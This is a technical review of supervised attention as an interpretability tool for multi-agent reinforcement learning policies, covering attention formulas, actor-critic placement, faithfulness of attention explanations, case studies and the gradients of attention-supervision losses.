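# Supervised attention as a way to make multi-agent reinforcement learning policies transparent

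## Attention inside a multi-agent policy

Supervised attention trains a neural network with an extra loss term that pushes its attention weights towards a target supplied by the designer. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one input contributes to a weighted sum inside the network. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn to act in a shared environment, these inputs can be teammates, messages or objects. The hope is that a person could read from the weights what an agent relied on when it acted.

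There is little research on interpreting multi-agent policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents in general, but *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) describes interpretability work on multi-agent systems as "anecdotal".

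### Several agents, each with a partial view

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent receives a description of its situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a new state and a number, the reward. It uses this feedback to learn to collect as much reward as possible over time. Its policy maps what the agent observes to a probability for each action, and a value function estimates how much reward is still to come. In large problems both are usually neural networks, so nobody can tell why a car braked just by looking inside the policy.

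*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes cooperative multi-agent problems as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes. All agents act at once, each based on its own observations. The environment then moves to a new state that depends on all their actions together, and the team receives one shared reward. No agent sees the full state. For example, a car at a junction may see the van ahead of it but not the lorry round the corner. Remembering earlier observations therefore helps, and the usual notation for agent *i*'s policy is $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, the probability of action $a_i$ given $h_i$, the history of what agent *i* has observed and done.

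Designers have to decide what information each agent can use during training and execution. They can give all observations to a central controller that picks every agent's action in both phases. This uses the most information, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents (five agents with five actions each have 3,125 combinations). Or they can let each agent learn alone and treat the others as part of the environment, which then keeps changing because the others are learning too. According to Amato, most work uses a compromise called centralised training for decentralised execution. The training algorithm may use anything a simulator can provide, including the true state and the other agents' observations, but after training each agent acts only on its own information.

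The common way to do this with explicit policies is to train two kinds of network. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates future reward, and in its centralised form it receives the histories $\mathbf{h}$ and actions $\mathbf{a}$ of the whole team. The critic's estimate $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ enters the update of agent *i*'s actor as a multiplier:

$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \,\right]$$

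Here $J$ is the expected total reward and $\psi_i$ are the actor's parameters. The higher the estimate, the more the update raises the probability of the action that agent *i* just took. The critic can use information that the agents will later lack because, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, critics are not used during execution.

### The attention formula

A policy that takes in several teammates needs some way to combine them. A plain average would treat them all alike. Attention computes a weighted average instead, with weights that depend on the situation. In the version that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) made standard, every participant is a vector. From its own observation the agent computes a query $q$. From each input *j* it computes a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$, using matrices that the network learns during training. Then:

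$$e_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_m \exp(e_m)}, \qquad z = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

The dot product $q \cdot k_j$ measures how well key *j* matches the query, and dividing by the square root of the key length $d_k$ stops the scores from growing too large. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weighted sum $z$ then goes to later layers, which compute a score for each action.

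An agent that drives a car might attend to three teammates, A, B and C. If their scores are 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the softmax turns them into weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Value vectors normally have many dimensions, but one dimension is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Teammate | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
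| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.52 |

In this car, a larger sum raises the score of the action "brake". The sum is 0.52, and the car brakes. B contributed 0.40 of that sum and A contributed 0.07, but someone who saw only the weights would probably say that the car braked because of A.

The weights are also relative. They add up to 1 even when no teammate matters, so the 0.7 is A's share of the weighting in this one sum and doesn't measure how much the sum affects the action.

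The designer's choice of inputs determines what an attention weight refers to. In *Action-Graph Policies* (2026), each input is a pair of an agent and one of its possible actions, so a weight links one such pair to another. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) applies attention to the cells of an image. A weight on a single cell means little to a person, so the method uses an object detector during training and adds up the weights over the cells that each object covers. The attention formula works for any number of inputs, so one network can also serve teams of different sizes. *Attentional Policies for Cross-Context Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds its actors out of attention partly for that reason.

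Many networks run several copies of the formula in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and join the results. These copies are called attention "heads". A network with four heads produces four weights for teammate A, and a reader has to decide what to do with them. *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* (Lee, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) averages the weights across heads, which is convenient but loses the differences between heads. In *Action-Graph Policies*, the mean over heads shows a coherent overall pattern, while the separate heads specialise in different coordination roles.

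Graph attention restricts which inputs can receive weight. The inputs are the nodes of a graph, and *Graph Attention Networks* (2017) computes scores only between a node and its neighbours, then applies a softmax over those neighbours. In a team of cars, the edges might connect cars within radio range of each other. A car outside that range contributes nothing because the graph excludes it, not because the policy learned to ignore it. For policies of this kind, *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) calls the weights on the edges "a natural first layer of attribution", but not reliable explanations on their own.

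### Attention in the actor and attention in the critic

Attention can be in the actor, the critic or both. The placement matters for explaining a deployed agent, because the actor's weights help form the sum from which the action follows, while the critic's weights affect only the estimate $Q$ in the update formula. In *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019), the critic attends to the other agents and each actor receives only its own observation.

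Suppose a critic gave teammate B a weight of 0.9 throughout training. The trained actor may have no sensor that can detect B. The critic's weights can suggest why the actor learned a certain habit, since they help explain the estimates that trained it, but they can't explain why the car braked just now, because the critic wasn't running.

Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, gave the actor and the critic separate attention layers and tested them in simulated soccer. The critic passes each player's original embedding (a learned vector summary of what the player observed and did) forward alongside the attention layer's output. They left this path out of the actor so that its later layers would have to rely on the attention output. They did this to make the players collaborate, but the choice is just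 as relevant to transparency. If information can bypass the attention layer and still affect the action, the attention weights describe only part of what the decision depends on. A recurrent network can allow this, because its memory may carry information from earlier steps that the current step's weights do not cover.

This design requires centralised execution, because every player's action depends on every teammate's observation at the moment of acting. Under decentralised execution, an actor can attend only to what its agent observes or receives as a message, so the attention weights can refer only to those inputs.

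### Adding a target to the loss

Ordinary training leaves the weights free to settle wherever they help to earn reward. Supervised attention adds a second demand:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \, D(\alpha, \alpha^{*})$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $\alpha$ is the vector of attention weights, and $\alpha^{*}$ is the attention target. $D$ measures the distance between the weights and the target, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. A common choice for $D$ is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_j \alpha^{*}_j \log \alpha_j$. If the target for the braking car puts all its weight on B, the cross-entropy is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. If the target puts everything on A, it is 0.36, because most of the car's attention is already on A. The added term does not include the value vectors or the action.

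Benintendi and colleagues use a loss of exactly this form to get agents from separate training runs to cooperate when they first meet. In their simplest test, two agents must pick the same card out of five. They deliberate for seven steps, then choose privately. Each agent receives a map of where its partner attended one step earlier. The loss trains each agent to attend to what its partner will attend to in the following steps, with nearer steps counting for more. Agents that had never trained together chose the same card about 82% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Without the attention loss, the rate fell to chance.

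A supervision loss can shape attention inside a multi-agent policy, and the change can affect behaviour. This is weaker evidence about transparency than it may look, because the partner in this system receives the attention as a signal, which is not the case in most policies. Benintendi and colleagues tested only AI partners and leave open whether a person could still interpret the signal. Their best setting for $\lambda$ ranged from 0.25 in the card game to 0.0001 in a foraging task, so a value that works in one environment is a poor guide to what will work in another.

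Lee and colleagues had earlier tried to steer attention through the reward. Their agents receive more reward when their attention maps resemble each other, so an agent can give up some similarity now for more task reward later. The method has no outside target for attention and influences the weights only through the reward, so it is not supervised attention in the sense used here. When Benintendi and colleagues ran it on the card game, agents coordinated perfectly with the partners they had trained with but only at chance level with unfamiliar ones, presumably because they had learned to look at the same thing by a private convention.

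### Readable, plausible and faithful

"Transparent" can mean several things, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers on language models do harm by treating them as the same. An explanation is readable if a person can understand it, plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. The weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are easy to read. If A is the car directly in front, they are also plausible, because a human driver would have looked there. They are faithful only if the decision to brake depended mostly on A, which the arithmetic in the table gives reason to doubt.

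Human approval can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge this, they would not need the explanation. Labels from people therefore measure plausibility. This is awkward for supervised attention, because some versions of the loss train attention to match human labels closely. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one that persuades a judge who relies on a model to predict reoffending.

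Better performance by users doesn't show that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reasons. They also hold that the claim that attention is interpretable by design, because it is part of the network, needs the same tests as any other.

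Some multi-agent work does keep the criteria apart. *Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing* (2026), on a controller for mobile networks, scores the policy's attention separately for sparsity, consistency across similar states and faithfulness. Sparsity is one minus the ratio of the attention entropy (a measure of how evenly the weights are spread) to its maximum. It is 0 when the weights are equal and 1 when a single input has all the weight; the braking car would get 0.27. Sparsity measures readability, since a few large weights are easier to take in than many small ones. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the attention weights and how strongly the system's total utility responds to each input. This seems a questionable measure of faithfulness, because an input can strongly affect total utility without affecting the action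 the policy picks.

Any faithfulness score is a proxy, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg favor asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, over asking whether it is faithful at all. For example, a car's attention weights might reflect its decisions well on an open motorway but badly at a crowded junction.

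## What attention weights show when only reward trains them

Several researchers have plotted the attention weights of agents trained on reward alone and reported that the agents attend to sensible things. Supervised attention has to improve on this baseline. If agents trained on reward alone already attend to the right teammate, adding a loss on attention would improve little.

### Tasks with a known right answer

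Attention weights are easiest to judge when the designers know which teammate matters. In 2019 Iqbal and Sha built such a task, Rover-Tower. Four rovers can't see their surroundings, while four towers can see where the rovers are and where they need to go. At the start of each episode the environment pairs every rover with a random tower, which can send it one of five signals. The pair loses reward in proportion to the rover's distance from its destination. Only the paired tower matters to each rover during that episode.

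Iqbal and Sha paired one rover with a fixed tower and plotted its attention weights. The weight on that tower was high, and the weights on other rovers were close to zero. When the rover had a different partner, the high weight moved to the new tower. The training loss didn't specify the correct tower, so reward alone can produce a correct attention pattern. However, these weights are in the critic, so they can't explain the rover's moves.

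They also trained a version whose critic had to give every other agent the same weight, which is 1/7 in a team of eight. It did badly in Rover-Tower. In Cooperative Navigation, where the agents share their reward, it scored −1.76 per episode against −1.74 for learned attention, with an error of 0.05 on each figure. This is a kind of intervention, but it involves training new agents, so it measures whether selective attention helps learning and can't show whether the weights explain a particular decision.

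In Cooperative Navigation, agents earn as much reward with equal attention weights as with learned ones. This suggests that reward does little to shape the weights, and the pattern they settle into may be partly accidental. A supervision loss could probably change them without reducing reward much. For the same reason, the changed weights might show little about what the agents need to know.

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-based Fault-tolerant Approach for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, used another task where the correct target of attention is known. Three agents navigate among three landmarks, but only one "gifted" agent observes the landmarks' true positions, while the other two receive inaccurate positions. The critic in their method, FT-Attn, is much like the one used for Rover-Tower and ought to learn to attend to the gifted agent.

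To follow the learning, they plotted the attention entropy of each head:

$$H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$$

Each agent attends to two others, so the entropy of its attention weights can be at most log 2, or about 0.69, and the curves start there. An agent that gives one teammate a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.33, even if the 0.9 goes to the misinformed teammate. A falling curve therefore shows that a head has become selective, but not that it selects well.

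Geng and colleagues drew heatmaps of the attention weights in teams of five with one to four "gifted" agents, meaning agents with correct position information. They concluded that agents pick out the correctly informed teammates and also choose among them. They took each agent's weights from the heads it seemed to use most, so the heatmaps could leave out heads with a different pattern. An agent in FT-Attn also can't attend to itself. When only one agent is gifted, it has to put all its weight on teammates with wrong positions, so a high weight in its row of the heatmap isn't a sign of trust.

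These heatmaps are illustrations, and Geng and colleagues did not test them by, for example, giving a gifted agent false positions halfway through an episode to see what changed. It is also unclear where the attention has its effect. Their equations give each actor only its own observation, yet in the hardest version of the task FT-Attn scored −42.48, close to the −41.25 of a baseline with optimal communication. Agents with wrong landmark positions could hardly score that well without information from a teammate, so the actors may receive more than their own observations.

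### Heatmaps from the network that acts

Motokawa and Sugawara's *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes DA6-X, a system in which attention is part of the network that chooses actions. DA6-X followed their 2021 system, MAT-DQN, which added a transformer (a network built from attention layers) to a deep Q-network. A deep Q-network estimates the value of each possible action, and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate, so there is no separate critic. The MAT-DQN agents, trained individually on a cooperative patrolling task, coordinated better than agents without attention. Motokawa and Sugawara used heatmaps of the attention weights to indicate which inputs had influenced the agents.

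DA6-X agents collect objects on a 25-by-25 grid. Each agent receives a 7-by-7 local view and, separately, its position on the whole map. Some versions also receive the positions of all objects. A first attention module compresses this map information into a vector, which Motokawa and Sugawara call the saliency vector. A second module updates that vector using the local view, and only the updated vector goes on to the layers that score the four possible moves. The heatmap shows the second module's attention weights, laid over the local view.

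Eight agents learned from reward alone, receiving +1 for collecting an object of the right type in the right region and −1 for a collision. "Type B" agents collect triangles in the top-right and bottom-left quarters of the map. "Type C" agents collect both types of object, but only in the top half. B and C therefore have reason to compete in the top right but not in the bottom left. Motokawa and Sugawara staged scenes in which a B agent, first alone and then with a C agent nearby, sees two objects.

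| Scene | B's weight on C | B's move without C | B's move with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right, C near the closer object | 0.128 | right | left |
| Bottom left, C near the closer object | 0.106 | right | right |
| Two equally distant objects | 0.062 | left | left |
| The same, with seven more objects out of sight to the right | 0.124 | right | right |

The first two scenes use agents that know their own position. The last two use agents that also know where all the objects are.

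Motokawa and Sugawara conclude that B has learned when coordination is worthwhile. In the top right, B gives way to C and goes for the farther object. In the bottom left, B ignores C, and they take the drop in weight from 0.128 to 0.106 as confirmation. They attribute the higher weight in the last scene to C possibly competing for the objects on the right.

Adding C to a scene is an intervention on B's input, although the paper uses it to illustrate the heatmaps and not to test them. As a test, it doesn't support the weights very well. C reverses B's move in the first scene and has no effect on it in the others. Yet the weight B gives C falls by only 0.022 from the first scene to the second, and is almost the same in the last scene as in the first.

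The scenes without C make that drop even harder to interpret. Between the top right and the bottom left, B's weight on the closer object rose from 0.177 to 0.229 and its weight on the farther one from 0.089 to 0.197, but B moved right both times. If a weight can rise by 0.108 without a change in the move, a fall of 0.022 is weak evidence of anything. However, C may have changed the scores of B's moves without changing which one scored highest, and four scenes are a very small sample.

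DA6-X takes in B's map position through the saliency vector and computes the move scores from that same vector, so position may affect the move directly as well as through the weights on the local view. An earlier version, DA3-X, fed such information straight into the final layers, where it could change the action without changing the heatmap. The DA6-X heatmap shows some of that influence, but perhaps not all of it.

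The attention helped the agents play better. With their own position as input, DA6-X agents collected about 457 objects per episode, compared with 411 for DA3-X agents built on the same learning algorithm. But Motokawa and Sugawara acknowledge that they showed explainability only qualitatively, and that the lack of a quantitative evaluation "may be fatal in critical applications" such as self-driving.

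*eDA3-X* (Motokawa and Sugawara, 2023) presents a related design that distinguishes standard, positional and class attention, and analyses positional attention for separate channels of the observation. This could help with a weakness of ordinary heatmaps, which show the weight on a cell but not which feature of that cell mattered. The paper's quantitative comparison covers reward, objects collected and collisions. These measure how well the agents play, and an agent can play well even if its attention weights are misleading.

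### Influence as an average over episodes

A single scene may be unrepresentative, so there is reason to average the weights over many. Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, with up to 1,000 agents on a social network. The agents try to work out whether a hidden value is 0 or 1. Some get a noisy private hint, and all of them see their neighbours' previous guesses. At each step an agent guesses 0, guesses 1 or waits. It is rewarded partly for being right and partly for agreeing with its neighbours. The policy includes attention over the neighbours' guesses and the agent's own last guess.

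They averaged each weight over 200 episodes of 20 steps and turned the averages into a score of "perceived importance":

$$I_i = \frac{1}{|N_i|} \sum_{j \in N_i} d_j \, w_{ji}$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of agents that observe agent *i*, $d_j$ is the number of agents that *j* observes, and $w_{ji}$ is the average weight that *j* gives to *i*. Multiplying by $d_j$ corrects for agents with many neighbours having less weight to give each one. If *j* observes five agents and gives one of them 0.4, the product is 2, which means that agent gets twice an equal share of *j*'s attention.

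Seier and colleagues compared their agents' attention scores with "likes" in a network of 1,000 accounts from the machine learning community on the social media site Bluesky, using likes as a measure of how much attention people pay to each other. The scores fitted best when agreement made up 80% of the agents' reward. They did about as well as the best simple rules, such as giving more weight to neighbours who share many of one's contacts. The fit was poor on a network of members of the US Congress, which the researchers attributed to motives that their model leaves out, such as political influence.

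This check is more demanding than a heatmap because the data come from outside the model. But it concerns people's behaviour, and likes may not measure influence even among people. It also compares distributions of scores within groups of accounts that have the same number of observers, so a model could match the distribution while giving the high scores to the wrong accounts.

The averages may also misrepresent what an agent relies on. Bluesky users don't like their own posts in this dataset, so the researchers removed each agent's weight on its own last guess and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. An agent with a weight of 0.8 on itself and 0.1 on each of two neighbours would then appear to divide its attention equally between the neighbours, although it attended mostly to itself. The weights also don't cover the policy's memory, and agents without that memory were much less accurate on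 the two social media networks.

Seier and colleagues also extracted the weights with all previous guesses set to the same value. These weights typically differed from the averages by about 1%, and by about 4% at most. This suggests that the average weights depend mostly on who the neighbours are and little on what they guess. Such weights may describe whom an agent generally listens to, but they can't explain why it switched from 0 to 1 at a particular step. The researchers compared the weights with likes. To test for influence, they would have had to change a neighbour's guess and see whether the agent's next guess changed too.

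### Attention scores and behaviour in single-agent games

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went further in linking attention to behaviour, but they studied single agents whose game-playing networks had no attention layers. They used "attention" to mean an attribution score, calculated after the fact by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the network's output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, according to how much each unit contributed, until every pixel has a share. They then added up the shares of the pixels in each object, such as a ball or a paddle, and averaged the totals over 50 inputs.

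In one experiment, agents played three versions of the video game Pong. The first had one ball. The second added a ball that earned no reward, and in the third, agents gained a point for hitting the extra ball and lost one for missing it. Agents ended up with higher attention scores on the original ball in the second version and on the extra ball in the third. The researchers then gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball that had received the most attention. Those trained with the unrewarded extra ball still went for it sometimes, in line with the attention they still gave it.

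The trials show that the scores correlate with behaviour, but not that attention causes it. An agent that earns points by hitting the extra ball will learn both to track it and to hit it, so the reward could explain both. Beylier and colleagues also state that swapping the balls' colours left the preferences unchanged, but the experiment they cite trained new agents with swapped colours and compared their attention scores, not their choices of ball.

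Their experiment with Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks, does include an intervention. They trained agents with four learning algorithms and then changed the colour of the bricks. Agents trained with two of the algorithms had about 60% of their attention on the bricks, and at some points in training they lost nearly all their reward after the change. Agents trained with the other two had about 20% of their attention on the bricks and played almost as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

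This is the best evidence in these studies for treating an attention measure as a sign of what an agent relies on. However, the measure is an attribution score from a single-agent game, and a network's own attention weights could behave differently. The share of attention on an object also does not equal the share of reward lost when that object changes. The agents with 20% of their attention on the bricks lost almost no reward when the bricks changed colour.

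## How a supervision loss changes attention weights

In tasks where the reward only loosely determines the attention weights, a supervision loss can change them fairly freely. In other tasks, the reward also pushes the weights toward particular values. A short calculation shows when the reward and the supervision loss favor the same weights, and which parts of the policy the supervision doesn't affect.

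### Two gradients on the same scores

The gradient of a loss with respect to a number is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the number, so a negative gradient raises the number and a positive one lowers it.

Attention weights come out of a softmax, so training changes them through the scores $e_j$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the reinforcement learning loss with respect to the weighted sum $z$. Because $z = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, a small rise in $\alpha_j$ changes the loss at the rate $g \cdot v_j$. But the weights have to add up to 1, so raising one score lowers every other weight:

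$$\frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial e_j} = \alpha_k(\delta_{kj} - \alpha_j)$$

Here $\delta_{kj}$ is 1 if *k* and *j* are the same input and 0 otherwise. The chain rule combines the two steps:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}}{\partial e_j} = \sum_k (g \cdot v_k)\,\alpha_k(\delta_{kj} - \alpha_j) = \alpha_j \, g \cdot (v_j - z)$$

Training on reward raises a teammate's attention score if that teammate's value vector lowers the loss by more than the current weighted average does. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive this rule for a single attention head in a network that predicts symbols. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) notes that the rule holds for any softmax module, including one inside a policy. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, proves that the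 rule matches a standard reinforcement learning update, with inputs in place of actions. In that update, an action becomes more likely if it did better than average.

The supervision gradient is simpler. With cross-entropy as the distance, $D = -\sum_k \alpha^{*}_k \log \alpha_k$, and since $\log \alpha_k = e_k - \log \sum_m \exp(e_m)$:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial e_j} = \alpha_j - \alpha^{*}_j$$

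The value vectors have dropped out, and so has $g$. Only the gap between the weight and its target remains.

The braking car had weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on teammates A, B and C, whose values were 0.1, 2.0 and 0.5, so the weighted sum was 0.52. Suppose the target puts all the weight on B. We can set $g = -1$ if braking worked out well, because a larger sum would then lower the loss, and $g = +1$ if braking was a mistake.

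| Teammate | Supervision gradient | Reward gradient, $g = -1$ | Reward gradient, $g = +1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.294 | −0.294 |
| B | −0.8 | −0.296 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.002 | −0.002 |

Both gradients raise B's score and lower A's when braking was right. If braking was wrong, the reward gradient lowers B's score, because B contributed most to the decision to brake, but the supervision gradient still raises it. The target may still be correct in that case, because B might be the right car to attend to and the policy might have responded to it with the wrong action.

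The reward gradient also contains the factor $\alpha_j$, so it is small when a teammate has little weight. Suppose the car had started with weights of 0.899, 0.001 and 0.1. With $g = -1$, the reward gradient on B's score would be about −0.002, and the supervision gradient would be −0.999. Training on reward alone would take a very long time to raise B's weight, even though B's value is the most useful of the three. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which concerns language models, points out that the gradient on a score also nearly disappears when the inputs all have similar effects on the output. This may have happened in Cooperative Navigation, where equal weights did as well as learned ones.

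### What λ decides

The total gradient on score *j* is

$$\alpha_j \, g \cdot (v_j - z) + \lambda(\alpha_j - \alpha^{*}_j)$$

so $\lambda$ decides which side wins when they disagree. In the example with $g = +1$, the total for B is $0.296 - 0.8\lambda$. B's score rises if $\lambda$ is above 0.37 and falls if it is below.

Even if the supervision loss has the larger effect on the first step, training may not reach the target. If $g$ stayed at +1 and the values never changed, training would drive C's weight to zero and B's weight to $\lambda / 1.9$, where 1.9 is the difference between B's value and A's. With $\lambda = 1$, B's weight would climb from 0.2 to about 0.53 and stop. It would reach 1 only if $\lambda$ were at least 1.9. In real training, $g$ changes from one decision to the next and its effects partly cancel, whereas the supervision gradient keeps the same direction as long as B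 is the target. A small $\lambda$ may therefore raise B's weight more over a long run than a single step suggests.

In machine translation, supervision moved attention closer to its target but did not make it match. *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention* (Liu, Utiyama and colleagues, 2016) trained a network's attention to match word alignments from a separate program, which record which Chinese word each English word translates. (*Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) added a similar term to the training loss.) Supervision cut the network's alignment error from 50.6% to 43.3%, still well above the separate program's 30.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger $\lambda$ would close some of the gap. They had tuned $\lambda$ for translation quality on a large dataset, settling on 0.3, and used 1 on a small one.

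The same issue arises with agents. Benintendi and colleagues chose very different values of $\lambda$ for different games, including the smallest value they tried for the foraging task and a cooking game. They wanted better coordination, so it made sense to choose $\lambda$ by how well the agents played. But for a designer who wants readable weights, tuning for reward is a problem because it will tend to favour a small $\lambda$ in exactly those tasks where the target and the reward conflict. It would be better to report both the reward and how closely the attention matches its target at several values of $\lambda$.

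A value of $\lambda$ also means little without the details of the loss. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), which studies image networks, describes a program that sums the attention loss over 12 layers with $\lambda = 3$. A program that averages over the layers needs $\lambda = 36$ to have the same effect. Likewise, with two agents and 50 time steps, summing the loss over agents and steps instead of averaging it makes the supervision 100 times stronger. Changing the distance measure can matter even more. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares seven losses for language models, and their sizes differed by four to five orders of magnitude.

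### What the loss leaves untouched

The supervision loss depends on the attention weights, which depend on the queries and keys. Its gradient therefore reaches the matrices that compute the queries and keys, and the earlier layers that feed them. It doesn't reach the matrix that computes the value vectors in the same attention layer, or any later layer, so the loss can change which inputs the agent attends to without making those inputs affect its actions.

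Suppose the car learns to put a weight of 1 on B, as the target requires, but B's value is 2.0 whatever B does. The supervision loss is zero, but the weighted sum is 2.0 whether B is stopping or speeding away, so B's behaviour has no effect on the braking through this layer. The supervision loss would also be zero if the later layers ignored the weighted sum.

Supervision does affect the values indirectly. If the keys and values share earlier layers, a change to those layers changes both. The reward also trains the values, and how strongly it does so depends on attention. For a single decision, Agarwal and colleagues' result for the values reduces to

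$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}}{\partial v_j} = \alpha_j \, g$$

For the same $g$, raising B's weight from 0.2 to 1 makes the reward gradient on B's value five times as large. Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a helpful value attracts attention, the extra attention gives it more training, and it becomes more helpful. A supervision loss could start this loop for a teammate that had been receiving little attention.

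This seems the best reason to expect that supervised attention will sometimes make an agent use the inputs it attends to. But that depends on the reward. If the car can drive just as well without B, training will do little to put useful information about B into the value vector. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, a study of medical imaging. Their loss brought attention closer to the parts of a scan that experts had marked, but they note that it does not by itself make those parts causally responsible for the prediction.

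### Choosing the distance

Cross-entropy is one of several ways to measure how far the weights are from their target. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\alpha^{*} \,\|\, \alpha) = \sum_j \alpha^{*}_j \log \frac{\alpha^{*}_j}{\alpha_j}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\alpha \,\|\, \alpha^{*}) = \sum_j \alpha_j \log \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha^{*}_j}$$

Forward KL equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the target. When the target is fixed, its entropy is constant, so the two losses have the same gradient and train the network identically. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* reports a numerical check in which the gradients differed only by rounding error.

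Reverse KL, on the right, penalises weight on inputs where the target is small. It is infinite if the target is zero for an input that has any weight, as with the target (0, 1, 0), so a designer would first have to replace the zeros with small positive numbers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both the weights and the target with their average, so it always stays finite.

With softmax attention, squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (\alpha_j - \alpha^{*}_j)^2$, can raise the score of an input whose weight is already too high. For the braking car, its gradient with respect to the scores is 0.252 for A, −0.228 for B and −0.024 for C. Training therefore raises C's score, although C's weight is above its target of zero, because A's weight is much further above its own target. Like the reward gradient, squared error also gives only a weak signal to neglected inputs. If B's weight is 0.001,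 its gradient is about −0.002, compared with −0.999 for cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy is better than squared error for drawing attention to a teammate that the policy ignores, but it pushes the attention weights just as hard when the target is wrong. If teammate B is mistakenly labeled as the target and the agent has good reason to ignore B, squared error will do less damage.

Researchers have compared these losses in other fields. Liu and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations. Their comparison also included a "multiplication" loss, the negative logarithm of the summed products of weights and targets. Harvey and colleagues trained attention over the slices of head scans and measured how often a slice that experts had marked received more weight than an unmarked one (0.5 is chance). *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) measured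 a small language model's accuracy on mathematics problems.

| Comparison | Cross-entropy or forward KL | Squared error | Reverse KL | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, BLEU | 40.0 | 39.4 | | 39.6 (multiplication) |
| Harvey and colleagues, marked slices | 0.871 | 0.834 | 0.869 | |
| *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, accuracy in % | 31.73 | | 32.36 | 32.85 (Jensen–Shannon) |

No single loss performs best in every comparison. In *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries* (2020), a study of turning questions into database queries, squared error beat cross-entropy by 0.6% and multiplication by 1.5%. Most of the differences between losses are small, and none of the comparisons involves a team of agents. Only Harvey and colleagues' scan measure evaluates the attention itself; the others evaluate task performance.

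### One relevant teammate or several

If B and C both matter, the designer has to decide how to divide the target weight between them. Liu and colleagues split it evenly when a word had several counterparts. Doing the same for the car would give a target of (0, 0.5, 0.5) and a cross-entropy gradient of 0.7 for A, −0.3 for B and −0.4 for C. C's score would rise faster than B's because C's weight is further from its target.

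Penalising only attention to A, without specifying how the policy should divide the rest, may lead the policy to neglect C. The loss is then A's weight, and its gradient with respect to the scores is 0.21 for A, −0.14 for B and −0.07 for C. B's score rises twice as fast as C's because B already had twice the weight, so the gap between them widens.

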